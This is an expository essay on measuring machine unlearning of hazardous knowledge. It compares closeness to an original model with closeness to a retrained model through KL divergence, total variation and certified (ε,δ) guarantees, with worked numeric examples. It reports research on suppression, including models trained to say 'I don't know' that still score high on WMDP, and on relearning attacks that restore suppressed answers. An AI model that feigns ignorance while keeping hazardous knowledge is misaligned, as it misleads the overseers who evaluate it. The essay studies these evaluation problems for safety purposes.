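# Original model or hazard-free retrained model: which reference an unlearning guarantee is measured against

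## The two models and the distances between them

Machine unlearning means altering a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never seen some of its training data. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and most early work served privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their data, and companies that had already trained models on those data wanted a cheaper remedy than retraining from scratch. Researchers later applied the term to removing knowledge that a language model arguably should not have at all, such as how to develop biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026), Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues argue that this broader use has caused a good deal of confusion. A common test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction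 Proxy), a set of four-choice questions. It has 1,273 questions on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry (*TULIP*, 2026).

People who use unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from a model usually want to say that the knowledge is gone and that the model is otherwise as useful as before. Retained usefulness depends on the unlearned model's distance from the original model, and removal depends on its distance from a model that never saw the hazardous text. In most cases, nobody has trained that second model.

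### Three models

Call the whole training corpus $D$. The forget set $F$ is the part whose influence someone wants to remove, and the retain set $R$ is everything else. Three models follow from this split, and *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) has the usual names for them:

- The original model is the product of training on all of $D$, hazardous knowledge included.
- The retrained model is what the same training procedure would have produced from $R$ alone.
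- The unlearned model is what comes out when someone applies an unlearning method to the original model.

*TULIP* calls the retrained model the "oracle", and *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) calls it the retain-only model. For a large language model, it is nearly always hypothetical. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons. Most people cannot afford the computation, and it is hard to find every passage bearing on the target in a massive corpus (even if everyone agrees on which passages are hazardous).

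The forget set $F$ has to stand for all the hazardous text in the corpus, and the sample that a developer gives the algorithm only indicates what that text is like. WMDP, for example, supplies PubMed papers for biosecurity and GitHub passages for cybersecurity. If $F$ were only those samples, the retrained model might have nearly as much hazardous knowledge as the original, because it would have trained on many similar texts. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a training set of shapes. Leaving out two circles when many others remain produces a retrained model that still recognises circles, but leaving out a star when stars are rare produces one that misclassifies that star. They propose the word "untraining" for removing the effect of particular examples, and would keep "unlearning" for approximating a model that never trained on any instance of the behaviour. A claim about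 weapons knowledge needs unlearning in this more demanding sense.

### Two claims

A preservation claim is a statement that the unlearned model stays close to the original. It normally covers a limited range of prompts, such as ordinary biology questions, because a model that matched the original on every prompt would have unlearned nothing. Both models exist, so anyone with access can compare their outputs directly.

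A removal claim is a statement that the unlearned model is close to the retrained model. Certified unlearning is a strict form that adds a proof that the two are statistically hard to tell apart. A removal claim does not imply that the unlearned model will fail hazardous questions. If the retrained model can answer some of them by generalising from the retain set, a perfectly unlearned model will answer them too. Triantafillou and colleagues describe this kind of unlearning as removing only the knowledge added by training on the forget set.

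A model's failure on hazardous questions does not establish that the knowledge has been removed. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, point out that WMDP scores a method by how far accuracy drops, without comparing the result to a retrained model. They interpret this as a measure of suppression, in which a model stops producing an answer but may retain the knowledge behind it. They advise readers of any unlearning paper to look for the guarantee it claims and the baseline for that guarantee.

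### Two things called a distribution

Saying that two models are "close" requires a measure of distance, and the usual measures compare probability distributions. In this literature, "distribution" can refer to either of two objects, which are easy to confuse.

A trained language model with fixed weights assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and samples from those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different tries. The probabilities of all possible answers make up the model's answer distribution for that prompt. A single output reveals little about this distribution. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that a model can answer wrongly when it always picks the most likely token and still give the true answer a non-trivial probability.

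Training typically starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order, so two runs on the same retain set produce somewhat different models. Yoon and colleagues write this as $\Theta_R \sim \mathsf{Train}(R)$, meaning that the retrained model is one random draw from a distribution over the models that the procedure could have produced. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) treats a model's output at a given input as random for this reason, even though each trained model in its setup gives only one output per input.

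A competition at the 2023 machine-learning conference NeurIPS compared models in this way. According to Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, entrants had to turn one original model, a small network trained on face images, into 512 unlearned models, which the organisers compared with 512 retrained ones. Liu also reports a criticism that all 512 unlearned models came from a single original, which was itself one random draw. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives this criticism some theoretical support. It proves, for a simple regression model, that two models trained on the same data in opposite orders diverge exponentially fast under gradient ascent (training in reverse, so that the error on the forget set grows). After a certain number of steps, they cannot both be near the same retrained model.

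It matters which distribution a guarantee is about because two training procedures can have the same average behavior over runs but produce very different individual models. Suppose every run of one procedure yields a model that answers a hazardous question correctly 5% of the time. With a second procedure, one run in twenty yields a model that always answers correctly, and the other nineteen yield models that never do. Both procedures average 5%, but a developer releases only one model, and under the second procedure it could be the one that always answers correctly.

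### One question, four kinds of answer

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the distances. It uses a single question whose correct answer would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, and every possible answer falls into one of four kinds. The table gives the probability of each kind under one original model and one retrained model.

| Kind of answer | Original model | Retrained model | Original minus retrained |
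|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.60 | 0.05 | +0.55 |
| Plausible but wrong | 0.25 | 0.74 | −0.49 |
| Refusal or "don't know" | 0.14 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| Gibberish | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. An event here is any set of answers, for instance "correct" or "anything other than a refusal". In symbols, with $P$ and $Q$ the two distributions,

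$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_{A}\,\lvert P(A)-Q(A)\rvert = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \lvert P(a)-Q(a)\rvert .$$

The largest gap is found on the set of answers to which the original model assigns a higher probability than the retrained model does. That set contains only the correct answer, so the gap is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. Half the sum of the absolute differences, (0.55 + 0.49 + 0.06 + 0)/2, is also 0.55. The distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. It also equals one minus the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller entry in each row, here 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.14 + 0.01 = 0.45.

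One way to get a feel for 0.55 is as a guessing game. Someone flips a fair coin to choose a model, shows you one answer, and asks which model it came from. The best strategy is to say "original" if the answer is correct and "retrained" otherwise, and it succeeds 77.5% of the time, against 50% for blind guessing. (Sorting into four kinds can only hide differences, never add them. If the two models make different sorts of mistakes, the distance between their full answer distributions is larger than 0.55.)

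KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) is the average log-ratio of the two distributions' probabilities, taken under the one written first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)} .$$

This distance is not symmetric. In the example, it is about 1.17 with the original model first. Most of that comes from the correct answer, which the original model gives often and is twelve times as likely to give as the retrained model. With the retrained model first, the distance is about 0.75, and nearly all of it comes from the plausible wrong answers.

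The gap between the two directions can be far wider than that. If an unlearned model always refuses this question, its divergence from the retrained model is $\ln(1/0.20)$, about 1.61, with the refusing model first. With the retrained model first, the divergence is infinite, because the retrained model sometimes gives answers that the refusing model never gives. Putting the unlearned model first heavily penalizes answers it gives that the retrained model would hardly ever give, including those that reveal leftover hazardous knowledge. The reverse order penalizes the loss of answers that the unlearned model has stopped giving.

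Published methods differ in which direction of the KL divergence they use. Yuan and colleagues describe a common training penalty that keeps the model useful by limiting KL divergence on the retain set, with the unlearned model first and the original model second. Cho and colleagues compare unlearned and retrained models by adding the divergences in both directions, estimating each from 100 sampled answers per question. In the four-answer example, this sum would be about 1.92.

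A bound on KL divergence also bounds total variation, which is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ by Pinsker's inequality, one of the standard facts listed in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024). The smaller of the two divergences above therefore gives an upper bound of 0.61 on total variation, whose true value is 0.55. A bound on total variation does not bound KL divergence, because KL can be infinite when one model gives a single rare answer that the other never gives, even if total variation is tiny.

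### How a model answers when it never learned

The retrained model in the table mostly gives fluent wrong answers instead of saying that it doesn't know. The best evidence comes from TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors are invented, researchers can fine-tune one copy of a model on all the pairs and another on everything except the forget set. The second copy stands in for the retrained model. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the second copy's answers on the forget set, and GPT-4o classed 74% of them as hallucinations. Asked about one author's parents, the model described a renowned makeup artist and a dedicated research scientist, but in the benchmark the father was a civil engineer and the mother was unemployed.

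Image models behave similarly. Cho and colleagues asked models that had never trained on Van Gogh's style for pictures in that style. The models produced a recognisable but wrong style, heavy on browns and blues with wavy backgrounds, and this style stayed the same across training seeds.

The TOFU figure probably shouldn't be applied directly to hazardous knowledge (and the 0.74 in the table is not an estimate from it). Fine-tuning on thousands of confident answers about authors presumably teaches a model to answer any question about an author confidently, whereas a chat assistant trained to admit ignorance might refuse more often. The stand-in model also answers correctly surprisingly often. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) includes correct answers from it that look hard to guess. Liu thinks we often can't say in advance what a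 retrained model would do with unfamiliar input. Still, in the cases anyone has examined, the usual result is a fluent wrong answer.

Refusal is poor evidence of ignorance, because a model can know the answer and still refuse. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a method that trains models to reply "I don't know" to hazardous questions. The models often refused in open conversation, but their accuracy on the WMDP multiple-choice questions stayed high, whereas a model that didn't know the answers would score near 25%. The researchers also added an "I don't know" option to the multiple-choice questions. Models unlearned by gradient ascent picked it often, but the rate fell towards chance once the researchers shuffled the options, because the models had been choosing by position.

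Gibberish is no better. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) has examples of a model that, after gradient ascent, answers every question with "always always always", including questions it was supposed to keep answering. Its scores for reproducing the forgotten answers are all zero, which on their own would look like complete success.

Some researchers want refusal anyway. Gu and colleagues regard an invented answer as dishonest, and *REDaCT* (2026), a method for reasoning models, presents a 100% refusal rate on the forget set as a success. Refusal is a sensible goal for a product, and a model that always refuses may well be safer to release than one that makes up chemistry, but this is a different goal from matching the retrained model. In the four-answer example, the total variation distance from the retrained model is 0.80 for a model that always refuses, 0.99 for one that produces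 only gibberish, and 0.55 for the original model, which still has all its hazardous knowledge.

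## What closeness to the original model proves

Most unlearning methods keep a model useful by penalising it for drifting away from the original. Their training loss has one term that pushes the model away from the forget set and another that pulls it towards the original on text worth keeping:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{unlearned}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\text{original}(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

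The KL divergence measures how much the two models' answer distributions differ for a prompt $x$ from the retain set. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much forgetting the developer will give up to reduce drift.

A model that stays close to the original on a prompt must give every kind of answer about as often as the original does. The developer wants this on a school biology question, but not on a question about making a pathogen more dangerous, because harmful answers would also stay about as likely as they were.

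### How training keeps a model close

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) lists eight standard baselines, which pair four forgetting methods with two retaining methods. The retaining methods are ordinary training on the retain set and the KL penalty. The forgetting methods include gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), a related but gentler method. According to *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), NPO is more stable because it also uses the original model as a reference, which limits how far the model moves from it.

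*CALIBURN* (2026) and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) put the unlearned model first in their KL penalties. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) puts the original model first and calls this the standard choice. All three cite the paper that introduced the TOFU benchmark. A penalty in either direction is weaker than a bound, because training can still produce a large divergence if that lowers the forgetting term enough. A developer who wants a guarantee has to measure the divergence after training.

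An early method for harmful knowledge took a less direct route. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, trained a copy of the original model to give harmful answers, computed how its weights had changed, and subtracted that change from the original. Their preservation module drives the copy away from the original on ordinary prompts, in the hope that subtraction will reverse the drift. It isn't obvious why this should work. For small changes, KL divergence depends on the square of the change, so the reversed change takes a model about as far from the original as the change itself did. (The signs in the printed update rule would actually pull the copy towards the original, which makes more sense.)

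The module helped somewhat. On Llama-2-7B, perplexity on ordinary prompts was 24.9 with the module and 30.5 without it, compared with 19.8 for the original model (lower perplexity means more predictable text). But a score for similarity to the original's answers fell from 0.85 to −1.21 even with the module, so the unlearned model wasn't especially close to the original.

Safety fine-tuning uses the same kind of penalty. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) train models to refuse harmful requests that an attacker has disguised, and to return to refusing if they have begun to comply. They add a KL penalty on ordinary chat prompts to limit side effects. In each training round, the penalty measures drift from the previous round's model, so only the first round measures drift from the starting model.

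### From KL divergence to the probability of a harmful answer

Take a single prompt and sort all possible answers into harmful and not harmful. Let $h_U$ be the probability that the unlearned model gives a harmful answer, and $h_O$ the same probability for the original. The divergence between the full answer distributions $U$ and $O$ then splits exactly into three terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(U\|O) = \mathrm{kl}(h_U\|h_O) + h_U\,\mathrm{KL}(U_{\text{harm}}\|O_{\text{harm}}) + (1-h_U)\,\mathrm{KL}(U_{\text{rest}}\|O_{\text{rest}}),$$

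where $\mathrm{kl}$ is the divergence between two distributions with only two outcomes:

$$\mathrm{kl}(h_U\|h_O) = h_U\ln\frac{h_U}{h_O} + (1-h_U)\ln\frac{1-h_U}{1-h_O}.$$

The other two terms compare how the models divide their probability among the harmful answers and among the rest. KL divergence is never negative, so the total is at least $\mathrm{kl}(h_U\|h_O)$. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which grouping outcomes can never increase the divergence. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses the same reduction to two outcomes as the key step in proving a refined version of Pinsker's inequality.

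Pinsker's inequality itself now takes only a little calculus. Hold $h_O$ fixed and vary $h_U$. The second derivative of $\mathrm{kl}$ is $1/(h_U(1-h_U))$, which is always at least 4, and both $\mathrm{kl}$ and its slope are zero where the two probabilities are equal. So $\mathrm{kl}(h_U\|h_O) \ge 2(h_U-h_O)^2$, and therefore

$$\lvert h_U-h_O\rvert \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(U\|O)/2}.$$

Solving the exact two-outcome formula numerically for $h_U$ gives a tighter limit. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) treats Pinsker's inequality as a relaxation of that formula and shows that the exact version gives much tighter statistical bounds when the probabilities are small.

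The derivation holds whether or not the answers are harmful. If the event is a correct answer to a particular algebra question, a divergence of 0.01 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) means the model's chance of answering correctly has changed by at most 7 percentage points. Closeness to the original is therefore a strong guarantee that the model's behavior on ordinary prompts is preserved.

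In the four-answer example, the original model answers the hazardous question correctly with probability 0.60. If $\mathrm{KL}(\text{unlearned}\|\text{original})$ on this prompt is at most 0.1 nats, then by Pinsker's inequality that probability can change by at most $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.22. The unlearned model therefore still gives the correct, harmful answer with probability at least about 0.38. The exact formula gives the same figure to two decimal places.

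Bringing the probability down to the retrained model's 0.05 takes a much larger divergence:

$$\mathrm{kl}(0.05\|0.60) = 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.60} + 0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.40} \approx 0.70 \text{ nats}.$$

With the original model first, the same change needs at least

$$\mathrm{kl}(0.60\|0.05) = 0.60\ln\frac{0.60}{0.05} + 0.40\ln\frac{0.40}{0.95} \approx 1.14 \text{ nats}.$$

The direction of the KL divergence hardly matters for small budgets. A limit of 0.1 nats keeps the harmful answer's probability at about 0.38 or above either way. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a paper on how much suppression a KL budget permits during fine-tuning, shows why: for small changes, the divergence is about half the mean squared change in log-probability. The permitted change therefore grows with the square root of the budget. The two directions differ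 more as the harmful answer gets rarer. Eliminating it completely takes at least 0.92 nats if the unlearned model comes first in the divergence, but the divergence is infinite if the original comes first.

The inequality can also be used in reverse, to calculate a minimum distance from the original model from a measured fall in harmful answers. On Llama-2-7B, Liu and colleagues' method cut the share of harmful answers to the forget-set prompts from 57% to 3%, as judged by GPT-4. If those shares are accurate, the divergence, with the unlearned model as its first argument, must average at least 0.70 nats over those prompts. The same minimum applies to any method that achieves this reduction.

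### Safe originals and hazardous originals

The same inequality is good news for a developer whose original model is safe. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) considers a company that lets customers fine-tune its safety-trained model on their own data, some of which may be harmful. A separate guard model scores the training text as it unfolds. Where the text looks safe, the customer's model learns to imitate it. Where it looks unsafe, a KL penalty pulls the customer's model back towards the company's original. The resulting theorem is

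$$\mathrm{Harm}(\text{fine-tuned}) \le \mathrm{Harm}(\text{original}) + \sqrt{2\varepsilon} + \delta,$$

where $\mathrm{Harm}$ is the probability of a harmful answer averaged over prompts, $\varepsilon$ is the average KL divergence with the fine-tuned model first, and $\delta$ is the guard's worst-case rate of missing harmful text. This is looser than it needs to be. The appendix acknowledges that $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ would do in place of $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, and one of its lemmas already gives the inequality without $\delta$.

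The method also did well in practice. Before fine-tuning, a small Llama model responded safely to 90% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark. Ordinary fine-tuning on entirely harmful examples cut this to 3%, whereas fine-tuning with the guard and the KL penalty left it at 89%. In a separate test on mostly harmless data, however, quadrupling the KL term's weight from its best setting lowered the AdvBench score from 95% to 82%. The theorem limits harm for a given divergence but doesn't guarantee that a heavier penalty will produce a safer model.

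The lemma behind the theorem limits the absolute difference between the two models' probabilities of harm, so it applies to falls as well as rises. If the original has hazardous knowledge and often reveals it, the lemma gives

$$\mathrm{Harm}(\text{unlearned}) \ge \mathrm{Harm}(\text{original}) - \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}.$$

The table shows both cases for one prompt, with the unlearned or fine-tuned model as the first argument of the divergence. The hazardous original gives the harmful answer with probability 0.60, and the safe original gives it with probability 0.01.

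| KL budget (nats) | Hazardous original: lowest possible, exact | Hazardous original: lowest possible, Pinsker | Safe original: highest possible, exact | Safe original: highest possible, Pinsker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

If the original model is safe, a divergence limit of 0.1 nats guarantees that the unlearned model gives the harmful answer at most 8% of the time, a much tighter bound than the 23% from Pinsker's inequality. If the original is hazardous, the same limit guarantees that the unlearned model still gives the harmful answer at least 38% of the time. A developer trying to remove hazardous knowledge therefore wants a small divergence on ordinary prompts but needs a large one on hazardous prompts.

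The usual retain penalty covers only ordinary prompts, so it gives the developer no bound on the hazardous ones. The unlearned model may have become much safer on those prompts, or it may not have changed.

### Whole answers and single tokens

The derivation uses the divergence between distributions over whole answers, while training code computes it one token at a time. *Shape it Up!* includes the standard result that the whole-answer divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, along answers sampled from the model that comes first in the divergence. An average of 0.01 nats per token over a 200-token answer therefore comes to 2 nats, at which point Pinsker's inequality permits any change in the model's behavior. Even the exact formula allows a 1% chance of giving the harmful answer to rise to about 58%. A reported KL divergence means little unless the developer also reports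 whether it is per token or per answer.

The sum also has to run over answers that the model itself would produce, but many retain penalties use fixed passages from the retain set. Akhondzadeh and colleagues show the risk by proving that two models can have identical training losses on a fixed set of answers even though one always returns to refusing after a harmful opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's next-token probabilities after different openings can vary independently. Real networks share weights across openings, so training on one opening usually affects others, but the loss alone doesn't ensure that it will.

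Their own penalty avoids this problem by sampling answers from the model under training, but two other features make it hard to convert into a guarantee. To save memory, the code keeps the reference model's most likely next tokens separate and groups all the others together. By the data-processing inequality, this can make the measured divergence smaller than the true one but never larger. The reference also changes after each round, so the permitted shifts accumulate. By Pinsker's inequality, four rounds at 0.1 nats each could move the probability of an answer by as much as 0.89 from where it started. These choices are reasonable for a training penalty, which is meant to discourage drift, but someone who wants to state a bound would have to measure the whole-answer divergence from the starting model separately.

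### What the bound leaves open

Even if a developer accepts a large divergence on hazardous prompts and the harmful answers disappear, the change could still be mere suppression. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for restoring refusals in reasoning models, derives the answer distribution closest to the original's that contains no answers a safety filter would reject. This distribution removes the rejected answers and scales up all the others in proportion. Its divergence from the original, with the new distribution first, is $-\ln\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the original's answers that the filter accepts.

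If the filter in the four-answer example rejects only the correct answer, which is the harmful one, then $\alpha$ is 0.40 and the divergence is 0.92 nats, the minimum for eliminating that answer. In the new distribution, plausible wrong answers have a probability of 0.625, refusals 0.35 and gibberish 0.025.

A developer could produce this distribution without any training, by putting a perfect filter after the original model and drawing new answers until one passes. The weights would be unchanged, so anyone who obtained them could run the model without the filter and recover all its hazardous knowledge. A model that had lost the knowledge could have the same answer distribution on this prompt, and so the same KL divergence from the original. The divergence depends only on how often each answer appears, so it can't be used to distinguish lost knowledge from suppressed knowledge.

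Experiments on relearning suggest that this matters in practice. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent or NPO, with and without a KL penalty, to make models forget certain answers, then fine-tuned the models on text that didn't contain those answers. Many of the answers came back. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, "Lorem ipsum" filler restored them about as well as passages about Harry Potter did. The filler can't have taught the models anything about the books, so the knowledge was presumably still in the weights.

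A small divergence doesn't even show that unlearning made the harmful answer less likely. In the worked example, the original model gives the harmful answer 60% of the time, and a divergence of 0.1 nats is compatible with any probability from 0.38 to 0.81, so the unlearned model could be more dangerous than the original. The original model has zero divergence from itself on every prompt, so it satisfies every bound of this kind, and a developer who skipped unlearning could truthfully report the best possible preservation result.

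## What closeness to the retrained model proves

A developer who skips unlearning should fail a removal test. If nobody can tell an unlearned model apart from the retrained model, the unlearned model can't have kept much from the forget set. Certified unlearning uses two numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, to define precisely how hard the two models must be to tell apart.

### The definition and its reference algorithm

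Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, defined the guarantee for a single training example. Retraining without the example gives one distribution over models, and training with the example and then removing it gives another. The definition requires that, for any set of models, the probability that the model is in that set differs between the two distributions by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. A looser version also allows a small additive error $\delta$. They adapted both versions from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much one person's data can affect the output of a computation.

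The current definition covers a whole forget set. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, require two inequalities to hold for every set $S$ of possible models:

$$\Pr[\Theta_U \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_{\text{ref}} \in S] + \delta, \qquad \Pr[\Theta_{\text{ref}} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_U \in S] + \delta.$$

Here $\Theta_U$ is the unlearned model and $\Theta_{\text{ref}}$ is the output of a reference algorithm that takes only the retain set $R$ as input. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, $\delta$ bounds the total variation distance between the distributions of $\Theta_U$ and $\Theta_{\text{ref}}$.

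Requiring the unlearned weights to be numerically close to the retrained ones is not enough, because even a tiny difference can reveal that a removed example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear model that has one weight for each training example, where the weight is exactly zero if that example was missing from training. If a removal method leaves the weight tiny but non-zero, anyone who inspects it can tell that the example was there.

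The choice of reference algorithm has loosened over time:

- Guo and colleagues use the training algorithm itself, so $\Theta_{\text{ref}} = \mathsf{Train}(R)$.
- Sekhari and colleagues (2021) train on $R$ and then run the unlearning method with an empty forget set.
- Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, accept any algorithm that uses only $R$, which includes both of the others. Their own proofs mostly use the version from Sekhari and colleagues.

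The newer references make proofs easier. Many certified methods add noise to the model and plain retraining doesn't, so the two outputs would differ even if no trace of the forget set remained. Adding the same noise to the retrained model removes that difference. The guarantee is then about closeness to a noisy retrained model, which may be much less capable than one without noise.

### How a method for neural networks earns the guarantee

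Koloskova and colleagues start from the original model and treat its weights as one long vector. The main version of their method has four steps:

1. Shrink the weight vector to length $C_0$ if it is longer than that. Any two models treated this way are at most $2C_0$ apart, however they were trained.
2. Fine-tune on the retain set, limiting the length of each gradient to $C_1$. With learning rate $\gamma$, two models going through the same step can drift apart by at most another $2\gamma C_1$.
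3. Add Gaussian noise to every weight after each step, and repeat for $T$ steps.
4. Fine-tune normally on the retain set to repair the damage. This step uses no forget data, so it can't weaken the guarantee.

The proof imagines a second run that starts from the retrained model and goes through the same steps. Nobody has to carry out this run. Its starting point differs from the original model by a bounded amount, and so does its drift, so enough noise will hide the difference. Without weight decay (a pull on all weights towards zero), the required noise variance per step is

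$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 T}\,(C_0 + C_1\gamma T)^2 .$$

The two terms in the brackets are half the maximum starting gap and half the maximum drift. The main advance here is that the argument works for any shape of loss. Guo and colleagues needed a linear model with a convex loss, meaning one with a single valley. Most later proofs for neural networks need a smooth loss, and often a known limit on how sharply it curves, which is hard to compute for a modern network.

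The remaining obstacle is model size. The simplest certified method adds all the noise at once, with standard deviation $C_0\sqrt{8\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\varepsilon$ on each weight, where $C_0$ is the maximum length of the entire weight vector. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this standard deviation is about 9.7 times $C_0$. The noise vector is then about 1,400 times as long as the weight vector for a model with 20,000 weights, and about 300,000 times as long for one with a billion. Spreading the noise over many steps reduces the amount added at each step, but by the formula above the total is no smaller. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that dimensionality makes very large models harder to handle.

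The experiments used networks of about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, with a random tenth of the data as the forget set. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method reached 40% accuracy in 10 passes through the data, compared with 18 for retraining. The lead was smaller at 50% accuracy, which took the method 23 passes and retraining 30.

This head start may not have come from the original model. In the one run whose settings the paper prints in full, weight decay halves every weight at each of 30 noisy steps. This shrinks the original weights to about a billionth of their size, far smaller than the added noise, and accuracy fell to nearly zero before the repair. Koloskova and colleagues take the quick recovery as a sign that useful information survived, but with those settings it seems more likely that the method had found a good random starting point for retraining.

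They also certified a larger model, ResNet-18, by freezing most of it and unlearning only a small network on top. This works because the frozen part was trained on public data that nobody had asked to remove. With a language model, the hazardous text is usually in the pretraining corpus, so the frozen part would contain the knowledge meant to be removed. The certificate also covers only the training examples that the developer lists, so any hazardous papers missing from the list count as permitted.

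### From ε and δ to the probability of a harmful answer

Suppose that a developer did have such a certificate for a language model, with the retrained model as the reference. Fix a prompt, and consider the chance that the method produces some model and that this model then gives a harmful answer. As Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, point out, indistinguishability survives any further processing of the models, and sampling an answer is further processing. The definition therefore gives

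$$h_U \le e^{\varepsilon} h_R + \delta,$$

where $h_U$ and $h_R$ are the probabilities of a harmful answer from the unlearned and retrained models. In the four-answer example, $h_R$ is 0.05. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the unlearned model gives the harmful answer at most $1.65 \times 0.05 + 0.01$, or about 9%, of the time. The original model gave it 60% of the time.

The table shows the limit for other values of $\varepsilon$, keeping $\delta$ at 0.01.

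| $\varepsilon$ | Limit if the retrained model's rate is 5% | Limit if the retrained model's rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.2% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 37.9% | 1.7% |
| 5 | none (the formula gives 743%) | 15.8% |

If the retrained model gives the harmful answer 5% of the time, the bound on the unlearned model's rate exceeds 100% once $\varepsilon$ passes about 3, so it no longer limits anything. At $\varepsilon = 5$, applying the other inequality to harmless answers limits the unlearned model's harmful rate only to 99.4%. A large $\varepsilon$ is more tolerable when the retrained model almost never gives the harmful answer, although the limit can never fall below $\delta$.

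Because the certificate covers the weights, it is much stronger than a bound on one answer. It covers any number of prompts, and it covers fine-tuning. If some relearning attack recovers the answer from the retrained model 2% of the time, it can succeed on the unlearned model at most 4.3% of the time at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$. A method that merely suppressed the answer would fail this test, because fine-tuning would bring back the knowledge far more often than it does in a model that never had it. (An attacker who also holds the original model falls outside the guarantee, but has little need of the unlearned one.)

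The certificate also limits the chance of releasing an unusually bad model. If retraining never produces a model that answers the hazardous question correctly more than half the time, the unlearning method produces one with probability at most $\delta$. This is a good reason to want $\delta$ well below 0.01, and Koloskova and colleagues use $10^{-5}$.

### What a certificate permits

All of these limits are relative to the reference. If the retrained model can work out the harmful answer from permitted text and gives it 60% of the time, the same certificate allows the unlearned model to give it up to 76% of the time, so the certificate can be correct even though the model is dangerous.

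The newer definition accepts any reference algorithm, so even a method that throws away the original model and returns an untrained network with random weights can satisfy it. A reference algorithm that ignores the retain set and also returns random weights matches this method exactly, so the method passes with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both zero. It also passes the version from Sekhari and colleagues, because running it on the retrained model gives random weights too. Only the original reference, $\mathsf{Train}(R)$, rules it out.

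A method that outputs a useless but harmless model passes the newest definition, and so does one that discards the original and downloads someone else's hazardous model, because its output doesn't depend on the developer's forget set. This is reasonable for privacy, since nobody's deleted data affected the result. But someone who wants to remove hazardous knowledge needs to name the reference and show separately that it is both useful and safe.

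A certificate also describes a procedure, not a particular file of weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that training on different datasets can produce the same weights. Neural networks usually learn from small batches of examples, and each update depends only on the average gradient over the batch. A dishonest developer can therefore replace every batch in the training log that contains a forgotten example with other examples that produce nearly the same average. The log then seems to show a model trained without the forget set, although the weights haven't changed.

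They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms, and that a developer can at most prove having run a suitable one. This is a serious problem for definitions of unlearning based on whether clean data could have produced the weights. It is less of a problem for the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition, because honest retraining would be very unlikely to draw exactly those batches in that order. Under that definition, leaving the model unchanged would still fail unless the forget set hardly affected training. But an outside evaluator who receives only the weights can't confirm the certificate, and has to rely on evidence about how the developer produced the weights.

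### Residual knowledge near the forget set

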